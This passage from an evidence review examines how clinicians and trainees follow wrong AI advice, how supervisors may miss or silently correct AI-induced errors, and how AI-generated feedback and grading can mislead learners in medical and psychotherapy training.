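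Some of these reversals were probably ordinary wavering, since the three photographs were harder than the rest. Participants changed right answers in up to 9% of cases even when the AI agreed with them. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only somewhere between 51% and 67% of cases (the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent). They were therefore about as likely to change their minds after wrong advice as after right advice. Their overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%, because most of the advice was right.

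### Does expertise protect?

Hedman and colleagues conclude that the most experienced physicians were not misled by the wrong advice. Their own results for the three wrongly labelled photographs suggest otherwise:

| Clinical experience | Right without AI | Right after wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

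The most experienced group's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than any other group's, but they were still the most accurate because they had known more to begin with. The researchers seem to base their conclusion on an index that divides the number of right answers people gave up by the number they kept, and they treat a value above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. The most experienced physicians scored 0.9, meaning they gave up about 47% of their right answers. The students scored 1.4, or about 58%. Experience therefore helped somewhat, although the most experienced group had only 34 people and the comparison uses only three photographs.

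The results of the skin diagnosis experiment published in Nature Medicine are more favorable to expertise. Columbia University reports that the AI's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady despite wrong advice. The people who deferred most to the AI also did worst without it, which fits the idea that knowledge protects against AI errors.

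However, the laypeople and physicians did different tasks, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians gave a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain what they saw. A physician can add the AI's wrong suggestion to such a list without removing the right disease. Depending on how the researchers scored the lists, wrong advice may have been less likely to lower the physicians' accuracy.

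*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers did the same task, looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. On some scans without an aneurysm, the AI had flagged a harmless feature of the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, but this is the clearest case of senior doctors resisting wrong advice that misled their juniors.

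### What makes a wrong output easier to catch

The experiments may conflict because some wrong outputs are much easier to check than others. A false aneurysm flag marks a specific place, where an expert can look and recognise a normal vessel. A BI-RADS category is an overall judgment, so a radiologist who disagrees with it can't settle the matter by checking a single feature. When the AI misses a cancer, no mark shows her where to look. This would explain why experienced readers handled false flags well in the aneurysm and eye-tracking experiments but did badly with wrong categories and missed cancers.

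*Augmentation or erosion?* similarly suggests that image reading and open-ended diagnosis differ because checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. The review cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians with access to GPT-4 dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or wrote poor prompts, but the trial didn't test either explanation. A supervisor who overrules a resident's AI-assisted diagnosis may therefore sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

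Timing may also explain some of the conflict, since physicians in the skin experiment deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) cites other research in which early suggestions improved accuracy more than late ones. Both findings can be true, because a doctor who hasn't yet formed an opinion is more open to advice, right or wrong. Committing to an answer first protects doctors only partly. Participants in the eardrum experiment had already diagnosed every photograph, and they still gave up about half of the right answers that the AI contradicted.

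Spitzer and colleagues studied the format of AI advice. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, which included the model's own mistakes. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, and a third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance.

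The list also seemed to make errors harder to reject. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop thinking about diseases that aren't on the list. If they are right, attendings in teaching hospitals may also be less likely to think of a missing diagnosis when residents present a differential, as they are taught to do.

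However, these percentages come from very few cases. GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in the list format, five in the plain format and four in the step-by-step format, and some of the wrong cases differed between formats. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Their main result also conflicts with the skin experiment, where physicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. The evidence is too weak to show which output format a supervisor should ask for.

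Even expert clinicians are also unlikely to notice some AI failures at the bedside. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the software missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been using it without realising how poor it was. Each saw one alert at a time, and a single false alert looks the same whether the system is usually right or usually wrong. Supervisors who review residents' cases one by one have the same difficulty spotting a tool's systematic errors.

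### With the AI on, and after it is off

Doctors who sometimes follow wrong advice can still do better overall with AI. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. AI support also reduced their reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, some of which readers may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). The trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

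This gain could coexist with the omission errors in the eye-tracking experiment if the AI misses few cancers. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI misses ten of them. If readers' sensitivity on those ten falls by 32 points, as it did in the experiment, they miss about three more cancers than they would have alone. A four-point improvement on the other 90 would more than make up for that. But in the experiment's deliberately difficult test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. At that rate, it would miss 35 of the 100, and readers would miss about 11 that they could have found alone. Whether the AI helps overall depends on how often it fails, which a screening programme can measure but a supervisor watching one resident can't.

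MASAI didn't test how well the radiologists would read mammograms once the AI was removed, and a supervisor needs to be able to read them unaided to make an independent check. The main evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI that highlights possible growths helps while it is on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't.

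According to the same review, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine practice. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

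Deskilling is one of several possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, and the patients examined without it may have differed between the two periods. For example, if doctors had started to save the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer adenomas in the others. Detection might also have already been falling, or have varied with the season. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

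Even if the decline was real, the endoscopists may have been less attentive during examinations without AI, rather than less skilled, because they had got used to the software pointing things out. In that case they could perhaps recover quickly, but three months of data can't show whether they did. These doctors had learned to find adenomas by eye before the software arrived, whereas a trainee who starts in the same unit now may never have to.

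## Why can an error pass through supervision uncorrected?

A supervisor who would recognise an AI tool's error in her own work may still miss it in a trainee's. She usually hears the trainee's conclusion without seeing the exchange with the AI that led to it, and the AI's confident wording can hide the trainee's doubts. She may anchor on that conclusion, ask the same tool for a second opinion, or know the tool less well than the trainee does. She is also often short of time, and most of the work she checks is right.

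Any of these seven conditions could cause a supervisor to miss an error at the third of the four steps. Researchers have measured some of them in other settings, but most conclusions about supervisors are inferences. None of the studies in this section observed supervisors reviewing a trainee's AI-assisted work, although such a study may exist.

### A conclusion without the exchange behind it

If the attending in the swollen-legs example had seen what the resident typed, he might have noticed that she never told the LLM how long the redness took to develop. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) argue in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* that LLMs make conversations about uncertain cases private. Clinicians used to talk such cases through with a colleague or supervisor, whose raised eyebrow or follow-up question could prompt them to think again. An LLM rarely challenges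 its user this way.

When a resident asks an LLM instead of her supervisor, he also loses the questions that would have shown him what she didn't know. He can't easily find this out by asking the LLM himself, because its answer depends on how the user describes the case, and even the same words can produce different answers. Supervisors may miss more errors as a result, but this is an inference, since Hunton and colleagues offer an argument and no measurements.

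The effect of polished wording on supervisors is also an inference. A trainee who is guessing often shows it by hedging or failing to explain why she prefers one diagnosis, and her supervisor then asks another question. If she repeats an LLM's reasons, she will probably sound surer than she would have alone, and she may feel surer too. Hunton and colleagues suggest that a confident answer can remove the unease that would have made a clinician ask for help, without resolving the clinical question. Experiments support the claim that trainees may feel surer, since explanations raised students' confidence in Khanna and colleagues' study even when the AI was wrong. The study did not test whether a supervisor would then ask fewer questions.

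### Judging a student by her presentation

How much this matters depends on how much supervisors rely on presentations. In *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses*, Gin, ten Cate and colleagues (2024) analysed notes on 24,187 feedback conversations involving 552 medical students and 4,926 supervisors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in 2020 and 2021. Each conversation followed a task that a supervisor had observed, such as a physical examination or a case presentation. Either the student or the supervisor wrote a short note and recorded an entrustment rating from 1 (needed complete guidance) to 4 (fairly independent).

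The researchers used a language model to find themes in the notes and tested which themes were associated with higher ratings. The odds ratios below show how much the odds of a higher rating changed when a theme was one standard deviation stronger.

| Supervisors' notes | Odds ratio | Students' notes | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, thorough or organised presentation | 1.37 | Concise, thorough or organised presentation | 1.60 |
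| Effective communication with the patient | 1.29 | General praise | 1.34 |
| Relevant details in the presentation | 1.16 | Effective communication with the patient | 1.20 |
| Proper sections in the presentation | 1.15 | Suggestions for improving clinical reasoning | 1.16 |
| Thorough assessment | 1.14 | Appropriate questions | 1.15 |
| Suggestions for improving the patient's history | 1.12 | Comprehensive and relevant physical examination | 1.14 |

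The UCSF news article *Study Reveals Discrepancies in How Medical Educators and Trainees Assess Competence* reports that supervisors "prioritized patient presentations", but the study supports a weaker claim. Supervisors wrote only 3,652 of the notes, and the form didn't ask them to explain their ratings. Presentations also ranked first in students' notes, with a stronger association than in supervisors'. The association in supervisors' notes is also modest. About 57% of all ratings were the highest possible, and an odds ratio of 1.37 would raise a 57% chance of that rating to about 64%.

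Still, three of the six themes in supervisors' notes concern how well the student organised and delivered a presentation, which an LLM can help with. Gin and colleagues suggest that supervisors may have good reason to value presentations, because presenting a case requires a student to take a history, examine the patient and interpret the findings. ChatGPT did not exist when the supervisors gave these ratings. A student can now give an LLM disorganised findings and get back an orderly case with a proposed diagnosis. If her supervisor rates her as he would have in 2021, he gives her credit for work she may not have done.

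Weak students probably gain the most from an LLM's help with presentations, since strong students already present well. Supervisors would therefore learn less from presentations about how students differ. Communication with the patient was associated with supervisors' ratings nearly as strongly as presentation was. It is harder for an LLM to supply, but someone has to be in the room to observe it.

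### Starting from the trainee's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An attending who opens a resident's report before looking at the scan may look mainly for what the report describes. AHRQ, the US government agency for healthcare quality research, describes a related problem, confirmation bias, in which clinicians examine an AI output less carefully if it agrees with what they already suspect.

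Supervisors who read a trainee's conclusion first may anchor on it, but this is an inference from experiments on early AI suggestions and on wrong advice attributed to human experts. Supervisors may be less susceptible because they know that residents make mistakes and looking for those mistakes is part of their job.

Supervisors don't accept everything. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, looked at 993 overnight CT and MRI scans from three weeks in 2022 at a hospital trust in Nottingham. Consultants reviewed the residents' reports the next morning and disagreed with 144 (14.5%). In 56 cases (5.6%), the difference could have changed the patient's treatment. The resident had missed a finding altogether in 45 of those cases, so the consultants evidently looked beyond what the residents had described.

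These figures include only the errors that a consultant noticed. If a resident and a consultant both missed a small bleed, the study counted the report as correct. To measure anchoring, researchers would need to compare the findings of consultants who saw the residents' reports with those of consultants who read the scans without them.

### Asking the same tool

A supervisor who doubts a trainee's answer may check it with an LLM, perhaps the same one the trainee used. The LLM may repeat the trainee's error, and the supervisor could mistake this for an independent second opinion.

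Suppose two unrelated sources each give a wrong answer in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. Now suppose the trainee and the supervisor ask the same tool, which is wrong in 5% of cases and always repeats its errors. Both will get a wrong answer in 5% of cases, and the supervisor learns nothing from getting the same answer as the trainee.

Real tools fall somewhere between these extremes. If the trainee's wrong answer came from a random error, the supervisor may get a different answer and notice the conflict. The supervisor may also describe the case better. An attending who had asked about the slow onset could have told the LLM about it, and might have got the right diagnosis. But if he had typed in only what the resident told him, he would have left out the slow onset, as she did. A second query is also unlikely to expose a systematic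 error, because the tool would probably repeat it.

Research on data labelling offers some support for the idea that supervisors miss more of a trainee's errors when both use the same tool. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite work showing that people who correct a machine's labels make more systematic errors than people who label everything themselves. They also warn that agreement between reviewers may overstate the quality of their work if all of them have seen the same machine suggestions. Neither point comes from clinical supervision, so applying them to it is an inference.

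The trainee may also know the tool better than the supervisor. Hunton and colleagues say this can complicate supervision, especially in unfamiliar cases where the supervisor is also less sure of the medicine. A supervisor who rarely uses LLMs may not realise how much the trainee's wording affected the answer, and she may hesitate to challenge someone who seems to understand the technology.

This too is an inference, and the gap may not be large everywhere, since most residents in Aronoff and Mueller's small survey had learned about new resources from attendings. A trainee who knows a tool well may also know its faults. Her skill would then reduce the number of errors that reach the supervisor, even if it makes the remaining ones harder to question.

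### Time, effort and rare errors

Researchers have measured how time pressure affects experts who use AI, but not experts who supervise. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure didn't change how often experts gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice, but their errors seemed larger when they had to hurry. This is only suggestive, because there were too few such cases for a formal statistical test. If the pattern holds for supervisors, a rushed attending might overlook no more errors than usual but make worse ones.

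The effort of making a correction is a separate problem from lack of time, and Beck and colleagues tested its effect on 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had prepared them. Each worker saw ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they judged the AI's to be wrong, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

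Workers who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. But they also rejected fewer suggestions that were right, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. It was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object, whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

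Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers made no clear difference. The type of error mattered much more. They caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

Objecting usually takes a supervisor more effort than typing in a number. If she disputes a resident's diagnosis, she may have to see the patient, change the orders and explain why. It is reasonable to infer that she will sometimes let a doubtful diagnosis stand, or change the orders without explaining. The experiment couldn't test whether supervisors skip the explanation, because its workers had no trainee to explain anything to.

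Supervisors also differ from online workers, who have little at stake. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), three studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias than the studies of online workers did. The mammogram experiments showed that experts are still susceptible, but the size of the effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to a hospital.

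AHRQ warns that automation complacency may grow as AI tools improve and errors become rarer. Researchers have measured complacency in people who monitor automated systems. Supervisors may become less watchful in the same way when they review a trainee who uses an AI tool, but this is an inference. If one in 50 of a resident's cases contains an AI error she has accepted, and her attending hears ten cases a day, he will encounter one such error about every five working days. If a better tool makes a fifth as many errors and the resident accepts the same share, he will encounter one about every five weeks, or once in 250 cases.

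Beck and colleagues found no sign that people quickly become less careful after seeing correct suggestions. Workers whose first three suggestions were all correct did no worse on the next seven than workers whose first three were all wrong. But the session covered only ten tables, which is very different from a supervisor hearing mostly correct presentations for months.

### Checking the scribe's note

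Hospitals that use ambient AI scribes rely on a clinician to review each draft. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) call this review a fragile safeguard. The clinician usually checks the note after the visit, sometimes after several similar ones, so she has to compare it with her memory of what the patient said. An invented finding may stand out, but an omission or a slight change of meaning, such as a tentative discussion recorded as a definite plan, can look plausible.

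A clinician's memory may also be worse when a scribe writes the note than when she writes it herself. AHRQ points to the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. A scribe could therefore make errors harder to catch partly because it saves the clinician the work of writing. Hospitals often introduce scribes to save time, and Preston and colleagues think this creates pressure to finish the review quickly. They doubt that training clinicians or making them accountable will solve the problem.

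Their argument is about how review could fail, and it does not include a count of the errors that clinicians leave in. Clinicians do catch some errors, as the physicians in the Davis pilot did.

When a trainee uses an AI scribe, she may also be the one who checks its notes. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten first-year doctors after simulated orthopaedic ward rounds with a scribe at an Irish hospital, where first-year doctors already write all the ward-round notes and discharge summaries. Those interviewed expected to have to check the AI's notes and had seen it make mistakes, such as writing "axial dressing" for "Aquacel dressing", a brand of wound dressing.

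One participant proposed that a single intern check and print the notes for everyone, which would free the others for urgent work. But another explained that the team sometimes splits up to see patients in different parts of the hospital. The intern might therefore have to check notes on conversations she didn't hear. She would also be one of the least experienced doctors on the team. If an attending then signs the notes because she has checked them, they may carry two signatures without anyone having properly checked them.

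Preston and colleagues add that writing notes gives trainees practice in deciding what matters and explaining their reasoning. A trainee who mostly edits drafts gets less of that practice, and her supervisor gets less evidence of how she thinks.

### Corrections the trainee never hears about

Even when a supervisor catches an error, the trainee may not find out. It is hard to say how often this happens. Radiology departments keep both the resident's draft and the final report, so they can count a supervisor's changes, but the studies below did not count how often anyone told the resident about them.

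Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, compared the draft and final versions of 78,625 reports at University Hospital Basel. Staff radiologists added or deleted an average of 4.1 words per report, and the average report was 131 words long. They made these changes after the resident had discussed the case with an attending and corrected the draft. In 2017, the department had introduced software that highlights the changes for residents, because feedback varied between attendings.

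Many of these corrections probably did no educational harm, even if nobody mentioned them. The most frequently changed words were "left", "right", and the German words *eine* ("a") and *keine* ("no"). A missing *k* can turn "no bleeding" into "a bleeding", but a resident whose dictation software dropped it still knows what she saw on the scan. Silent correction matters more when the resident believes what she wrote, and a count of changed words doesn't distinguish those errors from dictation errors.

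A low number of changes doesn't prove that a resident's work is good. Staff changed about nine words per report in neuroradiology and 0.2 per report on ordinary X-rays. X-ray reports are shorter and may contain fewer errors, but Vosshenrich and colleagues also note that staff in different subspecialties review reports differently.

In the Nottingham study, the hospital's alert process sent important corrections to the treating teams. A follow-up two years later found no documented harm to patients, including those whose scans had led to the most serious disagreements. But the night-shift resident needs a separate message, because she has usually gone home by the time the consultant reads her report. Dean and colleagues recommend structured feedback partly for this reason.

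The study also shows how hard it can be to spot a pattern in a resident's errors. Eleven residents wrote the reports and 48 consultants reviewed them, so disagreements averaged 13 per resident but only three per consultant. If a resident had learned a systematic error from an AI tool, several consultants might each have corrected it once and thought it was an isolated slip.

A record of corrections doesn't guarantee that residents learn from them. *Validation of an informatics tool to assess resident's progress* tracked differences between residents' reports and the final versions for seven months, and found that the rate of probably significant differences did not fall. The researchers blame rotations of only six weeks, because residents kept facing new kinds of cases and making mistakes on them.

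Supervisors may also avoid corrections because they are unpleasant to give. In the UCSF study, supervisors' notes were somewhat more positive in tone than students' notes, and Gin and colleagues suggest that supervisors may leave out criticism to protect the relationship. Students recorded criticism more directly in their notes, so at least some of it reached them.

### The chain in numbers

An invented example shows how missed errors and silent corrections add up. An AI tool produces 1,000 outputs for a trainee, and 50 of them are wrong. The trainee rejects 30 of the wrong ones and accepts 20. Her supervisor catches 14 of those 20 but corrects seven of them without telling her. Six errors stay in the work, and the trainee remains unaware of 13, the six her supervisor missed and the seven he corrected silently.

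Now suppose the supervisor uses the same tool as the trainee, and this doubles the share of errors he misses from 30% to 60%. This could happen if the tool repeats its error in 80% of cases, and he misses 70% of the errors it repeats and 20% of the others. He still silently corrects half of the errors he catches.

| | Supervisor checks without the tool | Supervisor uses the same tool |
|---|---|---|
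| Wrong outputs the trainee accepts | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the supervisor misses | 6 | 12 |
| Errors he corrects and explains | 7 | 4 |
| Errors he corrects silently | 7 | 4 |
| Errors that stay in the work | 6 | 12 |
| Errors that stay with the trainee | 13 | 16 |

In general, if the trainee accepts *A* errors, the supervisor misses a share *m* of them, and he silently corrects a share *s* of those he catches, then *Am* errors stay in the work. The number that stay with the trainee is:

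*A*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*]

The formula shows why better checking can't fully protect the trainee. If a supervisor catches all 20 errors but corrects half of them silently, the finished work has no errors, but the trainee is still unaware of ten she made. If the supervisor misses six errors but explains every correction, the trainee is unaware of only those six.

The example assumes an explanation always works and the trainee remembers every error nobody explains. She will forget some of the 13, discover others herself, and perhaps keep making a few that her supervisor did explain. Published error rates wouldn't make the estimate reliable, because they come from different tasks, tools and people, and the share of corrections that supervisors make silently would still be a guess.

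## What changes when AI supplies the feedback or the grade?

Trainees learn about their mistakes through feedback, so good feedback can stop an error from becoming a habit. But feedback from AI can also mislead a trainee about her own performance. Suppose a trainee therapist talks over her client for much of a session, and the software rates her empathy as good. She could check a diagnosis against a textbook or the patient's progress, but she has nothing comparable for checking this rating, and she is still learning to judge empathy herself.

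The feedback is also an assessment of the trainee, often from a system her training programme chose. She may worry that disputing criticism would look defensive, and she has little reason to dispute praise. Her supervisor may see the same score, so one wrong score can affect both her view of herself and his entrustment decision.

AI grading was still fairly uncommon in 2025. The Chronicle of Higher Education cites a survey by the American Association of Colleges and Universities in which 11% of faculty used AI to grade to some extent. It also cites an analysis of 74,000 conversations that people with university email addresses had with Claude, Anthropic's LLM, in May and June 2025. Only 7% of those conversations involved assessing students.

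### Undue credit, undue criticism and wrong explanations

An AI assessment can praise poor work (undue credit), criticise good work (undue criticism), or give the right score for the wrong reason. Most evidence on how students respond to these errors comes from schools and universities and covers the second of the four steps, in which the learner accepts the output.

In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied eighth-grade science students in the American Midwest who wrote essays about the physics of a roller coaster. PyrEval, an automatic system that doesn't use an LLM, checked each essay for six key ideas and showed the student which ones it had found. The researchers examined PyrEval's 360 judgements of 60 students' essays and found that 91 (25%) were wrong.

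| PyrEval's error | Number | Student revised that idea |
|---|---|---|
| Undue credit (marked a missing idea as present) | 67 | 15 (22%) |
| Undue criticism (marked a present idea as missing) | 24 | 22 (92%) |

The students knew that the feedback might be wrong, and their chart gave PyrEval's estimated accuracy for each idea. They still weren't suspicious of praise, although the praise was no more reliable than the criticism. About 26% of the ideas PyrEval marked as present were missing, and about 23% of those it marked as missing were present.

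Students also revised more often after undue criticism (92%) than after correct criticism (about 72%). They probably find it easier to restate an idea they already understand than to supply one they don't. If so, these students lost some time to undue criticism but missed a chance to learn something when they got undue credit. Dey and colleagues couldn't confirm that undue credit harmed learning. Students who left more of it uncorrected scored slightly lower on a later test, but the analysis included only 34 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

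*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) used surveys, interviews and a causal model to estimate how grading errors affected students who had to explain code in plain English. According to *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), undeserved credit harmed learning in that study, while undeserved criticism harmed only some students. The 2026 paper also describes earlier research in which students believed that an automatic grader marked more things wrong than a human would, so students seem to watch for undeserved criticism, the less harmful error.

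Undue criticism can make a learner give up something she was doing well. A trainee therapist might sit quietly with a grieving client and then read in AI feedback that she failed to respond. If she believes this, she'll learn to fill silences she was right to leave. She may also be unable to tell whether the feedback is right. *Strategies for deploying unreliable AI graders in high-transparency high-stakes exams* describes a university exam in which students who received no credit couldn't reliably tell whether the software had made a mistake, even though they could compare their answers with correct solutions. Giving students several attempts could correct undue criticism of the first, but more wrong answers then received credit. A training programme that allowed several attempts would probably get fewer complaints but give more undue credit.

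A correct score can make a wrong explanation easy to miss. In *PyEvalAI* (2025), university tutors checked the AI's scores and written feedback for 277 student solutions to notebook exercises, which combine code and text.

| | Tutors kept the AI's feedback text | Tutors changed the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors kept the AI's score | 160 (57.8%) | 22 (7.9%) |
| Tutors changed the score | 24 (8.7%) | 71 (25.6%) |

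The tutors changed 93 feedback texts but accepted the accompanying score for 22 of them. A department that audited only the scores would have missed nearly a quarter of the faulty texts. There may have been more faulty texts, since the tutors worked from the AI's output and could have left some of its errors uncorrected.

In therapy training, a wrong explanation could lead a trainee to practise the wrong thing. Suppose a trainee scores low for empathy because she interrupts clients. If the software gives the correct score but attributes it to asking too many questions, she may ask fewer questions and keep interrupting. Her supervisor would agree with the score and might not read the explanation.

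LLMs that grade essays may be particularly prone to giving undeserved credit. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports a test in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays using four kinds of prompt. ChatGPT's average marks were higher than the human markers' in all but one case. For one essay, the gap was 40 marks out of 100.

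### How AI supports psychotherapy supervision

A supervisor of trainee therapists can review only a few of their sessions, and AI tools are meant to cover more. The software records a session, transcribes it and labels what the therapist said, for example as a question or as a reflection (a statement that restates what the client has expressed). It then calculates measures such as the ratio of reflections to questions and the therapist's share of the talking. An LLM can turn these measures into draft feedback for the supervisor to edit or discuss. *Using AI-Supported Supervision in a University Telemental Health Training Clinic* (Sheperis and Sadeh-Sharvit, 2023) describes a clinic where AI also wrote progress notes and helped with case conceptualisation, the therapist's account of what is causing and maintaining a client's problems.

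A mistake in labeling a trainee's speech can carry through to the feedback. Suppose a trainee makes 20 reflections and asks 20 questions, a reflection-to-question ratio of 1.0. If the software mislabels five of the reflections as questions because her voice rose at the end, the ratio falls to 15 to 25, or 0.6. The draft feedback may then include sensible-sounding advice to reflect more. A supervisor who sees only the ratio and the advice would have no reason to object.

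The measures also leave out much of what matters in therapy. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, 2026), a report by a work group of psychologists, notes that these tools can't assess the quality of the alliance between therapist and client. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Gavazzi (2026) describes a client who pauses for three seconds and whose voice catches when he mentions his father. A transcript might record only his words. Software that scored the transcript could then criticise the trainee for changing her approach at that point, because it would have no record of the pause or the catch in his voice that she was responding to.

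AI-written notes could also distort supervision by showing the supervisor more about a client's anxiety, for example, than about how the trainee treated it. The Society cites work by Castro and colleagues (2026) suggesting that AI scribes overemphasise symptoms and record too little of what the clinician did. It therefore advises supervisors to check notes specifically for the treatment plan and the reasons for each intervention.

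Other tools look for mistakes directly. According to the Society, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on common therapeutic errors to locate a problematic remark, classify the error and write feedback on it. A supervisor could then check the feedback by listening to the specific remark.

### What trainees' satisfaction can show

*Can AI Technologies Support Clinical Supervision?* (Cioffi, Ragozzino et al., 2025) compares feedback from ChatGPT-4 and an experienced human supervisor on one anonymised case. The case material included the client's history, a psychological assessment and the therapist's account of the first three sessions. The supervisor wrote one piece of feedback and ChatGPT wrote two, one without preparation and one after a prompt that introduced it to Gestalt therapy, an approach that emphasises present experience and the relationship between therapist and client. The researchers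 call the prompted version "pre-trained", but they didn't retrain the model.

Trainees in Gestalt therapy rated the feedback on 16 items, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), without knowing who or what had written it. There were 25 ratings of the unprepared ChatGPT, 24 of the prompted version and 22 of the human supervisor. The researchers grouped the items into four areas:

| Area | Result |
|---|---|
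| Relational and emotional quality | Prompted ChatGPT and the human supervisor both rated above unprepared ChatGPT |
| Teaching and technical quality | No significant difference |
| Support for the treatment | No significant difference |
| Professional orientation and fit to the trainee's level | Prompted ChatGPT rated above both of the others |

The Society adds that trainees rated the human supervisor significantly higher for constructively identifying areas for improvement. This is arguably the most important item for catching errors.

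Cioffi and colleagues write that a prompted AI has the potential to give "accurate supervisory feedback" in specific areas, but they measured only satisfaction. To test accuracy, they would have needed a reference, such as a list of the therapist's mistakes agreed on by independent experts, and a count of how many each piece of feedback identified. Trainees can't provide that reference, since they may not know what the feedback missed. They may also like feedback for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as its warmth. The eighth-grade students in Dey and colleagues' study left most undeserved credit uncorrected, and they would presumably have been satisfied with it.

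The comparison also used only one case and one human supervisor, and a different supervisor might have reversed the result. The three pieces of feedback covered different subjects. The prompted ChatGPT wrote about how the therapist used her own experience, while the human wrote about the therapeutic relationship and the use of metaphor, so the ratings may partly reflect which subject the trainees preferred. Because everyone worked from a written case, nobody could compare the feedback with what had happened in the session.

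### What agreement with human raters means for one trainee

A better test of automated scoring is to have trained human raters score the same sessions. The Society's section on supervision describes measures such as talking time and reflection-to-question ratios but gives no figures for how well the software agrees with human raters. A training clinic should ask a vendor for those figures and needs to know how to read them.

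Percentage agreement can be misleading. If 10 of a therapist's 100 statements are reflections, software that never detects a reflection will still agree with a human rater on 90 of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, but humans don't reach that either. Two researchers in Dey and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.768 when judging whether an idea was present in an essay, which is much simpler than judging whether a therapist showed empathy.

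Software that agrees well with expert raters on average can still give an individual trainee the wrong result. For example, on a scale from 0 to 60 with a pass mark of 40, a trainee whom expert raters would give 42 should pass. If the software's scores vary around the experts' score with a standard deviation of 4 points, she has about a 31% chance of failing on a single session. Averaging four sessions reduces this to about 16%, provided the errors are independent.

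Averaging doesn't help if the software makes the same error every time. If it consistently gives her four points too few because it mishandles her accent, she'll average 38 no matter how many sessions it scores. The software could still rank most of the other trainees correctly, so the overall agreement would look good.

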